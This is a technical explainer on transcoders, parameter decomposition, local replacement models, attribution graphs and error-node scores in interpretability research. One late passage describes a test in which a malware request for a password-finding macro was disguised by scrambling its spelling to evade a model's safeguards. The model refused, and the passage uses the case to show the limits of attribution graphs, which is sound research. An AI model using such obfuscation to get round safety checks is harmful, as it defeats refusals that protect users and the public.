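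In the toy network, a transcoder can produce the correct final output by compensating for an earlier error instead of matching its MLP. Suppose that training in error-propagating mode changes transcoder 2's decoder weight from 1.2 to 2.125. On an input of 2.8 it now adds 1.7, and the stream ends at exactly 4.5, as in the original. The MLP would have added only 1.4, so the transcoder adds 0.3 too much, which offsets the effect of the earlier shortfall. On the correct input of 3, it adds 2.125 where the MLP adds 1.5. The final value is therefore 0.425 too high in clean-input evaluation and 0.625 too high when transcoder 2 is the only replacement. Before this training, the single-layer error was 0.3.

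Unfamiliar inputs alone are unlikely to explain a loss increase of 2.9 to 3.5. Altered inputs were unfamiliar to the single-layer PLTs too, yet their loss rose by less than 1 when all four ran together. The failure of error-propagating PLTs on clean inputs also suggests that they don't copy the MLPs faithfully, since a good copy of an MLP should do well on the inputs that the MLP itself receives.

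The experiment doesn't establish that the PLTs were specifically cancelling errors. End-to-end training doesn't constrain the residual stream between layers, so the PLTs may have learned to encode information there differently from the original model. Either way, they work together but are poor substitutes for individual MLPs.

Evidence also suggests that end-to-end training makes features less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders from different random seeds, matched each feature in one run to its nearest counterpart in another, and averaged the cosine similarities. Layerwise training gave 0.81 for PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs, while end-to-end training gave 0.44 and 0.35. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe the same weakness in SAEs trained purely end to end, which vary with the seed and route computation differently. They also note that these SAEs increase loss less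 at the same sparsity and use fewer features to represent variation that barely affects the output.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a method that leaves less room for compensation. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviate as VPD, doesn't train a new function to imitate each MLP. It splits the network's own weight matrices into simple parts and looks for the few parts that each input needs. Each matrix $W$ becomes

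$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $V_c$ is the direction a part reads from, $U_c$ is the direction it writes to, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. Bushnaq and colleagues call the parts subcomponents.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ that can take any value from $g_c$ to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be kept, scaled down or removed. Training penalizes changes in the original network's predictions under both random masks and masks that an optimizer has chosen to change those predictions as much as possible. Additional penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low.

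If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, and a lenient test would count both as unnecessary. The adversarial masks help prevent this mistake because an adversary can remove just one of the two and expose the dependence.

The decomposition covered all 24 attention and MLP matrices in the four-layer model. It had roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with importance above zero, cross-entropy rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols.

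They give two reasons for this stability. First, training with random and adversarial masks exposes the decomposition to many partial removals, including some that resemble clean-input and error-propagating replacement. Second, the masked network keeps the original's architecture and nonlinearities, so each masked MLP carries out a subset of the original's computation. In the recursion, a masked MLP is more likely than a transcoder to respond to a deviation as the original would, because its slopes come from the same weights and nonlinearity.

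Transcoders still do better than VPD under the protocol they were trained for. In clean-input evaluation, clean-input PLTs with 16 active features increased cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Single-layer PLTs also beat VPD in single-layer evaluation, and the best error-propagating PLTs matched the lower end of VPD's range. VPD did better at every level of sparsity when the transcoders used their usual layerwise objective, but lost this advantage when all the methods were trained end to end. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the remaining gap as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since a model that can compensate for a particular pattern of errors should score better on that pattern.

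That explanation is plausible, but similar scores under three protocols are necessary for faithfulness and don't guarantee it. VPD's robustness also has limits. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization and 25 after 160, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. VPD's directions were also only modestly reproducible across seeds, with similarities of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for layerwise PLTs. The case for VPD over transcoders therefore rests mainly on its stability across protocols, which Bushnaq and colleagues have so far shown only in a small, shallow network.

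### Late layers and early layers in an image model

Replacing progressively more layers is another way to study how errors accumulate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* does this for CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space and labels an image with the class name whose embedding is most similar. CLIP's 12-layer image network divides the image into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds a summary token whose final vector represents the whole image. The researchers trained transcoders on the original model's activations, then ran them in error-propagating mode over a growing block of layers that always included the last one.

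The table gives the percentage of images that the version with larger patches, ViT-B/32, labeled correctly with 128 active features per token.

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, PLT | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, PLT | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
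| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five layers does almost no damage, even though they include layers 7 to 9, where the CLT's reconstruction is worst. The damage appears when the replaced block extends into earlier layers, which the CLT reconstructs better. The recursion would predict this if later layers enlarge early errors or merely fail to remove them.

A second possible explanation is that errors in earlier layers have more chances to affect CLIP's answer. CLIP computes its answer from the summary token, which receives information from the patches only through attention. An error in a patch's last MLP output comes after the final attention layer, so it can't affect the label. An error one layer earlier can reach the summary token through only one attention layer, while an error in the first layer can do so through 11. The study always replaced a block of layers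 ending at the last one, so it can't show whether early layers are harder to replace or whether the problem is replacing more layers. Replacing only the first five layers would help to settle this.

When the researchers replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token alone, accuracy stayed near the original level even with all 12 layers included (61.74% on CIFAR-100 with CLTs). Errors could still build up across the layers at that position, but the patches kept their own MLPs and continued to supply clean information, which was evidently enough to keep those errors from ruining the prediction. The researchers suggest that the summary token is also less sensitive to an error at any single layer because it draws on many layers.

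Small differences in reconstruction can have a large effect on accuracy when every layer is replaced at every token. Three types of CLT with different activation functions, fitted on ImageNet-100 to ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, left 5.0%, 5.5% and 9.2% of the variance unexplained, averaged over layers. Full replacement reduced accuracy by 1.2, 3.4 and 13.6 percentage points respectively. Unexplained variance less than doubled from best to worst, while the loss in accuracy grew about elevenfold. Other differences between the three types may also have contributed.

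### Reducing the accumulation

Cross-layer decoders ought to help, because a feature that reads the stream early, while the deviation is still small, can write directly to much later layers, so its information doesn't have to pass through every transcoder in between. Results are mixed. CLTs agreed with the original model more often than PLTs in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, but did slightly worse when all of CLIP's layers were replaced, and were just as brittle under end-to-end training.

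The shortcut can also hide intermediate steps in the computation. Suppose a feature in layer 1 of the original network activates one in layer 5, which activates one in layer 9. A CLT can let the layer 1 feature write directly to the later outputs and omit the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean network whose true circuit is known. The CLT replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of single-step circuits that produced the same behavior. A cross-layer connection can therefore reduce accumulated error by removing some of the computation that a researcher wants to find.

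End-to-end losses are less risky when they supplement layerwise training instead of replacing it. For Google's open collection of SAEs and transcoders, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, first trained on reconstruction error alone and then fine-tuned a few of the models briefly on

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}.$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term, and $\alpha$ rescales that term to the same size as the MSE. The MSE term still ties each transcoder to its own MLP's output, which should leave less room for compensation. A mismatch test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues ran could show whether it does in practice.

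Another approach is to make each layer's errors harmless to the next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained transcoders that predict the whole residual stream after a layer, not just the MLP's output. They first trained each one to predict the next state directly, with 64 active features. They then fine-tuned the transcoders with 32 active features, starting at the last layer and working backwards. At each step, the next layer's encoder, already trained and now frozen, reads the predicted state. The loss compares the features it activates with those it activates on the true state:

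$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \|\hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\|^2.$$

This penalizes an error only if it changes the next layer's features. If those features matched perfectly, the error would not spread further along a chain of such transcoders, because each one computes its prediction from its features alone.

To separate the effect of this objective from that of the extra training, Kaneko and colleagues trained a control version on GPT-2 Large that followed the same schedule but kept predicting the dense state. The control reconstructed that state slightly better, leaving 13.7% of its variance unexplained, compared with 14.2% for the sparse-to-sparse version. But the sparse-to-sparse version's errors did less damage when one layer at a time was replaced, with an average KL divergence of 0.046, compared with 0.068 for the control.

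With transcoders at every layer, KL divergence was 0.137 for ordinary transcoders, 0.101 for the control and 0.083 for the sparse-to-sparse version. About two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary transcoders came with the control, and one-third from the new objective. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, rose by 11.8%, 8.4% and 6.8%, respectively. Kaneko and colleagues caution that these figures describe the baseline for their steering experiments and don't measure the fidelity of a recursive chain. Each encoder also takes the original model's activations as input during fine-tuning. The results support the idea of directing errors to where they do less harm, but they don't yet show that chained fine-tuning prevents compounding.

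The most direct safeguard against compensation is to mix original and replacement layers during training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) does this to study how fine-tuning changed a 28-layer model into one that reasons at length. It keeps the MLPs from before fine-tuning and trains a transcoder beside each to supply the change that fine-tuning made to the MLP's output. Its "bridging" losses take the residual stream from partway through the replacement model, run it through the remaining layers of the original fine-tuned model, and penalize any change in the prediction. They also do the reverse. These losses penalize a transcoder that relies on later transcoders to correct its mistakes, because the original layers don't make those corrections.

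Hu and colleagues then replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. KL divergence was always lower than with every layer replaced, and it fell steadily as they restored more of the original model's layers, as one would expect if each transcoder did its own layer's work. Without the bridging losses, the residual stream stayed close to the original's in squared error, but KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. A small squared error evidently did not guarantee that the original model's later layers could use the stream.

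These transcoders had an easier task than usual, since the retained MLPs did most of the computation and at most about ten features were active per token. With the transcoders, the most likely next token differed from the target model's at 9.2% to 13.6% of positions, depending on sparsity, compared with 28.5% without them. Errors could also accumulate over long answers, because the model has to read its own earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues had to cut off 12% of the sparsest version's benchmark answers because the text had become repetitive, compared with 3.3% for the densest version and 0.2% for the target model.

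## Building the local replacement model for one prompt

The local replacement model corrects each transcoder's error on the prompt, so the errors don't compound. A researcher can therefore use it to explain a single prediction even if the transcoders don't work well together without this correction.

### Four steps

1. Run the original network on the prompt. Store the attention pattern of every head, the divisor of every normalization step, and the input $x^\ell$ and output $y^\ell$ of every MLP at every token position.
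2. Give each stored $x^\ell$ to the transcoder's encoder to obtain the feature activations $a^\ell$, then use the decoders to compute the reconstructions $\hat y^\ell$.
3. Subtract each reconstruction from the true output to obtain the error term, $\epsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$.
4. Run the network again with the stored attention patterns and divisors, replacing each MLP with its transcoder plus $\epsilon^\ell$.

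The local replacement model has one error vector for each MLP at each token position. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLPs, so a ten-token prompt has 170 error vectors.

### Why every layer matches

Bars mark quantities in the local model, and $\mathrm{FrozenAttn}^\ell$ stands for an attention layer that uses its stored pattern. Leaving normalization aside, the second run with a CLT computes

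$$\bar x^\ell = \bar h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{FrozenAttn}^\ell(\bar h^{\ell-1}), \qquad \bar a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell \bar x^\ell),$$

$$\bar h^\ell = \bar x^\ell + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \bar a^{\ell'} + \epsilon^\ell.$$

Both runs start from the same token embeddings, so $\bar h^0 = h^0$. Now suppose that the two streams agree at every token position as they enter layer $\ell$, and that all features in earlier layers have the same activations as in step 2. Each attention head applies the same matrices to the same vectors and weights the results by the same pattern, so its output is the same and $\bar x^\ell = x^\ell$. The encoder therefore receives the same input as in step 2, which gives $\bar a^\ell = a^\ell$. The decoder contributions add up to $\hat y^\ell$, and the error term supplies the rest:

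$$\bar h^\ell = x^\ell + \hat y^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat y^\ell) = x^\ell + y^\ell = h^\ell.$$

The streams are identical again when they enter the next layer, so the same argument applies to each remaining layer. The output layer therefore receives identical streams and produces the same logits.

Error corrections are enough for an exact match, though Barez and colleagues list frozen attention and frozen normalization as conditions too. Because the corrections make the residual stream match the original, recomputing the attention patterns and normalization divisors from it would give the same values as the stored ones. Freezing therefore doesn't change any values in this run, but it matters when a researcher asks how one part of the model affects another.

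The local replacement model matches the original model only up to rounding error. Mazur and colleagues found that their image generator's optimized attention code gave slightly different results from an explicit calculation with the stored patterns, because it adds numbers in a different order. They stored a second correction for attention to offset this difference, but some rounding error still built up with depth. In an example from one prompt and denoising step, the mean absolute difference after the last of the 16 modified blocks was about 0.006 in the image stream and 0.018 in the text stream.

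### What freezing makes possible

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and divisors, so they can treat the local model as one very large fully connected network that spans all token positions. The features' activation functions are its only nonlinearities, so everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear.

Freezing the attention pattern removes the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights that sum to 1. Doubling a feature's activation could otherwise change both which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them. Freezing leaves only the second effect, which is linear, so the graph omits any influence a feature has on attention patterns.

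Normalization is a problem because its divisor depends on the whole stream. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Dividing by that length leaves contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the second vector would reduce the divisor to 3 and raise the first contribution to 1, even though the first vector had not changed. With the divisor frozen at 5, the first contribution stays at 0.6. Some forms of normalization also subtract the mean of the vector's entries. Mazur and colleagues left this step unfrozen because it is already linear.

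The MLPs need different treatment because they are the part of the network that the features are meant to explain. When researchers calculate the direct effect of one feature on another, they also block any effect that passes through an MLP or feature in between, so that the result doesn't include indirect effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does this by applying a stop-gradient to the feature activations, which keeps their values but treats them as constants when calculating gradients.

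### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of nodes. Each receives influence along one direction in the residual stream, adds a vector to the stream, or does both.

| Node | One for each | Receives influence along | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Token in the prompt | Nothing | The token's embedding |
| Feature | Active feature at each token position | Its encoder vector | Its activation times its decoder vector or vectors |
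| Error | MLP and token position | Nothing | The error term |
| Output | Likely next token | The token's output vector minus the average over all tokens | Nothing |

Subtracting the average from an output node's vector removes effects that raise every token's logit equally, which wouldn't change the probabilities. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the error terms are stored constants.

An edge's strength is the direct contribution of its source to its target. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, Ameisen and colleagues' formula is equivalent to

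$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian of the target's input with respect to the residual stream at the source's position after layer $\ell$, computed in the original network with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization divisors.

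The formula sums over layers because a CLT feature writes to several of them. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, each of those additions can affect the target separately. The sum stops before $\ell_t$ because a feature reads the input to its layer's MLP, so that MLP's output can't affect it. With PLTs, only the term for $\ell_s$ remains, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the weight as the product of a decoder, a frozen Jacobian and an encoder. For an embedding or error node, the vector it adds to the stream replaces $a_s d_s^\ell$, and there is again only one term.

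The Jacobian adds up every linear path from source to target. At each layer a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by $W_O W_V$. Suppose the source is at position 3 and the target at position 5 in the next layer, with two attention heads between them and no normalization. The residual stream alone can't carry anything from one position to another, so there are two paths:

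| Path | Attention weight | Dot product of $e_t$ with $W_O W_V d_s$ | Contribution to $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The total weight is 0.2, so a source with an activation of 3 contributes 0.6. The edge records only this total, which hides the partial cancellation between the two heads.

The number of paths from a source to a target grows exponentially with the number of attention layers between them. At each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip attention by staying in the residual stream. With eight heads per layer and ten layers, that gives about 3.5 billion combinations, even before counting the token positions along the way. A program can avoid listing them by running one backward pass from the target, the same kind of calculation that computes gradients in training. This gives the target's sensitivity to the residual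 stream at every earlier layer and position. The dot products of these sensitivities with the vectors that earlier nodes add to the stream give all the target's incoming edges. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of target nodes rather than the number of paths.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the result with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word strengthen features at the end of the prompt that promote its initial letter, and these strengthen features that promote "DAG". The edges from the words to the letters depend on attention heads, which carry the information to the final position.

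### Incoming edges add up

Because everything before a feature's activation function is linear, its pre-activation $h_t$, the number that goes into that function, is a sum:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

The sum runs over all earlier embedding, feature and error nodes at the same or earlier positions, and $b_t$ collects the constants. Ameisen and colleagues' encoder has no bias, so they give the pre-activation as the sum of the edges alone. Mazur and colleagues' constants include encoder and decoder biases, shifts in the normalization steps, and the constant part of attention. They kept the decoder biases out of the error nodes so that an error node contains only what the transcoder failed to capture, though the sums would be correct either way.

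The decomposition applies to the pre-activation, not the activation, because the activation function can reduce a sum of many contributions to zero. Mazur and colleagues point out that the decomposition is therefore informative even for inactive features. For example, it can show that several earlier features raised a feature's pre-activation towards its threshold while another kept it below.

### The two-layer network with error terms

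On an input of 2, the stream in the original toy network goes to 3 and then to 4.5. Feature 1 contributes 0.8 where the first MLP contributes 1, so the first error term is 0.2. Feature 2 now receives the correct value of 3, so its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2) = 1$. It contributes 1.2 where the second MLP contributes 1.5, so the second error term is 0.3.

With these error terms, the local model's stream becomes $2 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 3$ after the first layer and $3 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.5$ after the second. Without them, the final value was 3.76. The attribution graph breaks down both feature 2's pre-activation and the final output:

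| Source | Contribution to feature 2's pre-activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error node 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias of feature 2 | −2 | None |
| Feature 2 | None | 1.2 |
| Error node 2 | None | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 4.5 |

The input and the bias cancel, so feature 2 is active only because of feature 1 and the first error node. Without the error node, the pre-activation would be 0.8, and the incoming edges would no longer account for the activation of 1.

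The second column lists only direct contributions. Feature 1 also affects the output through feature 2. It supplies 0.8 of feature 2's pre-activation, and the decoder multiplies this by 1.2, giving an indirect contribution of 0.96. This brings feature 1's total to 1.76. In a full-sized graph, researchers follow such chains of edges to find routes from the prompt to the prediction.

### What an exact match can't establish

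The error terms are correct for one input only. Suppose a researcher keeps the terms 0.2 and 0.3 but changes the input to 4:

| | Original network | Local model with the old error terms | Replacement model, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Added by layer 1 | 2 | 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Stream after layer 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Added by layer 2 | 3 | 5.52 + 0.3 = 5.82 | 5.28 |
| Stream after layer 2 | 9 | 12.42 | 11.68 |

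Reusing the old error terms gives a worse result than using none. Both transcoders output too little on an input of 2 but too much on an input of 4, where the correct error terms would be −0.4 and −1.8. In a language model, the stored error terms and attention patterns may not even fit a new prompt. Each error term belongs to a particular token position, and an attention pattern has a row and column for every token, so a prompt of a different length needs new ones.

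An exact match is no evidence that the dictionary is good, even on the prompt the local replacement model was built for. Suppose the toy network's transcoders had no features. Every reconstruction would be zero, the error terms would be 1 and 1.5, and the stream would still go from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The graph would attribute the output to the input and two error nodes, and we would learn nothing about what the MLPs do. A dictionary of random features would also give an exact match.

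Mazur and colleagues' software shows this independence directly, because it doesn't run the transcoders when it calculates edges. It inserts the stored MLP output instead, since a reconstruction plus its error always equals that output. It uses the stored activations and decoder vectors only to divide the output among features.

### The comparison with a Taylor approximation

Ameisen and colleagues say that the local replacement model is similar in spirit to a Taylor approximation, which stands in for a complicated function near a chosen point. Both agree with the original close to that point and diverge further away. The comparison explains why the toy model is right at 2 and badly wrong at 4, but the construction doesn't guarantee as much agreement close to the point as the comparison suggests.

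A local replacement model is certain to match the original model's output on its prompt, but unlike a first-order Taylor approximation, it may not match the slope. When the toy network's input rises slightly from 2, the original's output rises by $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ per unit, while the local model's rises by $1.8 \times 2.2 = 3.96$. An input of 2.1 gives 4.725 in the original and 4.896 in the local model. The error terms can't correct this because they are constants, which shift the output without changing its slope. Transcoders that respond to small changes as their MLPs do would bring the slopes closer together, but we can't tell whether they do from the exact match in output.

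The attribution graph simplifies the local model further by holding the set of active features fixed, whereas the local model still has thresholds. In the toy network, feature 2 switches off when the input falls below about 1.44, and the slope drops from 3.96 to 1.8. The graph calculated at an input of 2 doesn't show this threshold. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a local replacement model can match the original's activations and outputs while using different mechanisms, and they perturb both models to look for such differences.

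### The circuit-tracer library

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds these graphs for models with publicly available weights. Anthropic announced the library's release in May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, cautioning that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

A user loads a network and its transcoders together as a `ReplacementModel` object. The library's `attribute` function takes one prompt and returns a graph with error nodes, so it uses the local construction, even though the object's name suggests a global replacement model. By default, the function chooses the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. It then calculates the direct effects between nodes and stores them in a matrix. Users can also request a graph for the difference between two logits,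 which can help explain why the model gave one token a higher probability than the other.

Graphs need pruning to be readable. The default settings on the *circuit-tracer* package's PyPI page keep the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues used the same thresholds and found that pruning typically reduced the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. A pruned graph no longer satisfies the sum exactly. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs, pruning raised the average discrepancy by about 4 percentage points.

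*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that calculating a graph takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the version with 14 billion. Mazur and colleagues' own software took about 40 minutes per graph for the image generator, whose images each have 1,024 positions.

Memory is a tighter constraint. Transcoders are often much larger than the network they are used to explain, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The 2025 version of their library was designed for networks that fit entirely on one processor.

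Long prompts are also difficult because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the size of the matrix grows with the square of that length. The library therefore keeps at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes in a graph by default. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs have roughly 100 active features per token, so a 75-token prompt would reach this limit, and the matrix would have more than 56 million entries for the features alone.

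The library also needs a transcoder for every MLP in the network, so most users can study only models for which someone has already trained a full set. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and the Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0 adds OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion. The Gemma 3 models require a backend that the page describes as experimental, and as slower and less memory-efficient than the default.

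## What a local model leaves unexplained: error nodes and frozen attention

An attribution graph can leave part of a prediction unexplained for two reasons. Some of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace it back to the prompt. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what a head copied from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. Researchers can measure how much influence comes from error nodes, but the missing attention computation has no node in the graph, so it is easier to overlook.

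### Scoring the error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the graph's edges. Some edges are negative, so they take absolute values (setting negative edges to zero is an alternative), then rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let $A$ be the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so $A^2$ holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ holds that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix

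$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward through the layers. The row of $B$ for an output node gives every other node's influence on that output. If the graph has several output nodes, their rows are averaged, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of end-to-end paths that go entirely through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming edges that come from features or tokens, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

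Both scores can be understood through a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each source with a probability equal to its rescaled edge weight. The walk stops when it reaches a token or an error node, since neither has incoming edges. The replacement score is the probability that the walk stops at a token. The completeness score is the share of steps, over many walks, that don't land on an error node.

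The two-layer toy network has these rescaled edges on an input of 2, with the biases set aside because they aren't nodes:

| Target | Input | Feature 1 | Error node 1 | Feature 2 | Error node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Feature 2 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 | | |
| Output | 0.444 | 0.178 | 0.044 | 0.267 | 0.067 |

The input influences the output directly (0.444), through feature 1 alone (0.178), through feature 2 alone (0.267 × 0.667 = 0.178), and through both features in turn (0.267 × 0.267 = 0.071). These add up to a replacement score of 0.87. The other 0.13 of the influence comes from the two error nodes. The completeness score is higher, at 0.91, because a walk back from the output takes about 1.5 steps on average, and only the last step can land on an error node.

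Taking absolute values can make error nodes look less important than they are. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 2, and removing the error node would halve it. The rescaled edge from the error node is 1/20, so it counts as 5% of the feature's input in both scores.

### Why the two scores can differ

In the random walk, the probability of stopping at an error node equals the average number of steps multiplied by the share of steps that land on one. If $R$ is the replacement score, $C$ the completeness score and $L$ the average number of steps, then

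$$1 - R = L\,(1 - C).$$

Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if each step is equally well explained. This helps to explain a pair of example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, made with 10-million-feature dictionaries for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average steps implied |
|---|---|---|---|
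| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

A step backwards is about equally likely to land on an error node in either graph (20% and 22%). The PLT graph scores much lower on replacement because its paths are longer and so are more likely to reach an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measured path lengths directly on a different prompt, about capital cities, and found averages of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs.

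The CLT's advantage therefore comes partly from its shorter paths, which aren't always more accurate. In the PLT graph for the capital-cities prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in a chain. The CLT graph leaves this chain out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it, but the shortcut would still raise the CLT's replacement score.

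They also averaged both scores over 260 prompts from the Pile. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores most, while adding features brought large but diminishing gains. They use the scores to compare methods and to flag prompts that their method handles badly, but not as targets to optimize.

Neither score measures whether the features are interpretable. If a researcher used every MLP neuron as a feature, there would be no error nodes and the replacement score would be 1, but the graph would be unreadable. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between dictionaries with similar numbers of active features per token.

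### Pruning and grouping

Most graphs that people look at are pruned, and pruning adds a further gap. To measure it, Ameisen and colleagues recalculate the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. They give this example for a prompt that asks for the acronym of a fictional organization:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
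| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, but pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by 0.12. At the default setting, nearly a third of the weighted input to the remaining nodes comes from error nodes or from features pruned from the graph. Because pruning can lower the score without any change in the dictionary, scores for pruned and full graphs aren't comparable.

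Researchers often simplify graphs further by combining similar features into groups, called supernodes, and showing only the most interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues don't score the simplified diagrams because these often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognizes a math problem.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores grouped graphs using versions of the two measures from Neuronpedia. Its method first keeps the most influential features, enough to account for 95% of total feature influence. This typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700, which the method then sorts into groups. Only influence through grouped features counts as explained, so a feature that the transcoder captured well still lowers the score if it doesn't belong to a group. A low score may therefore reflect the grouping rather than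 the transcoder.

### When error nodes dominate

Error nodes can make a graph useless for the question a researcher wants to answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request by scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the words for an office macro that finds passwords. The model refused. At the scrambled tokens, almost all the nodes in the graph were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but they could not be traced back to the words that had activated them.

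This is expected because the CLT saw little text like this in training. But it is a serious limitation because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text on purpose. A researcher studying such attempts will probably find more error nodes than one studying questions about capital cities, and average scores on ordinary text won't reflect the difference.

The computation behind error nodes can be essential to the model's behavior, as Marks and colleagues found when they removed the residual stream errors from their SAE circuits. Error nodes keep this contribution in the graph but leave it unexplained, so Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

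A graph with few error nodes can also be incomplete, because it shows only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and questions switch off "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but they don't appear in the graph. The team found them by pairing prompts about known entities, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one prompt from each pair. The replacement and completeness scores wouldn't have revealed the omission, since they only describe influence on nodes already in the graph.

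### Good local scores don't guarantee good global ones

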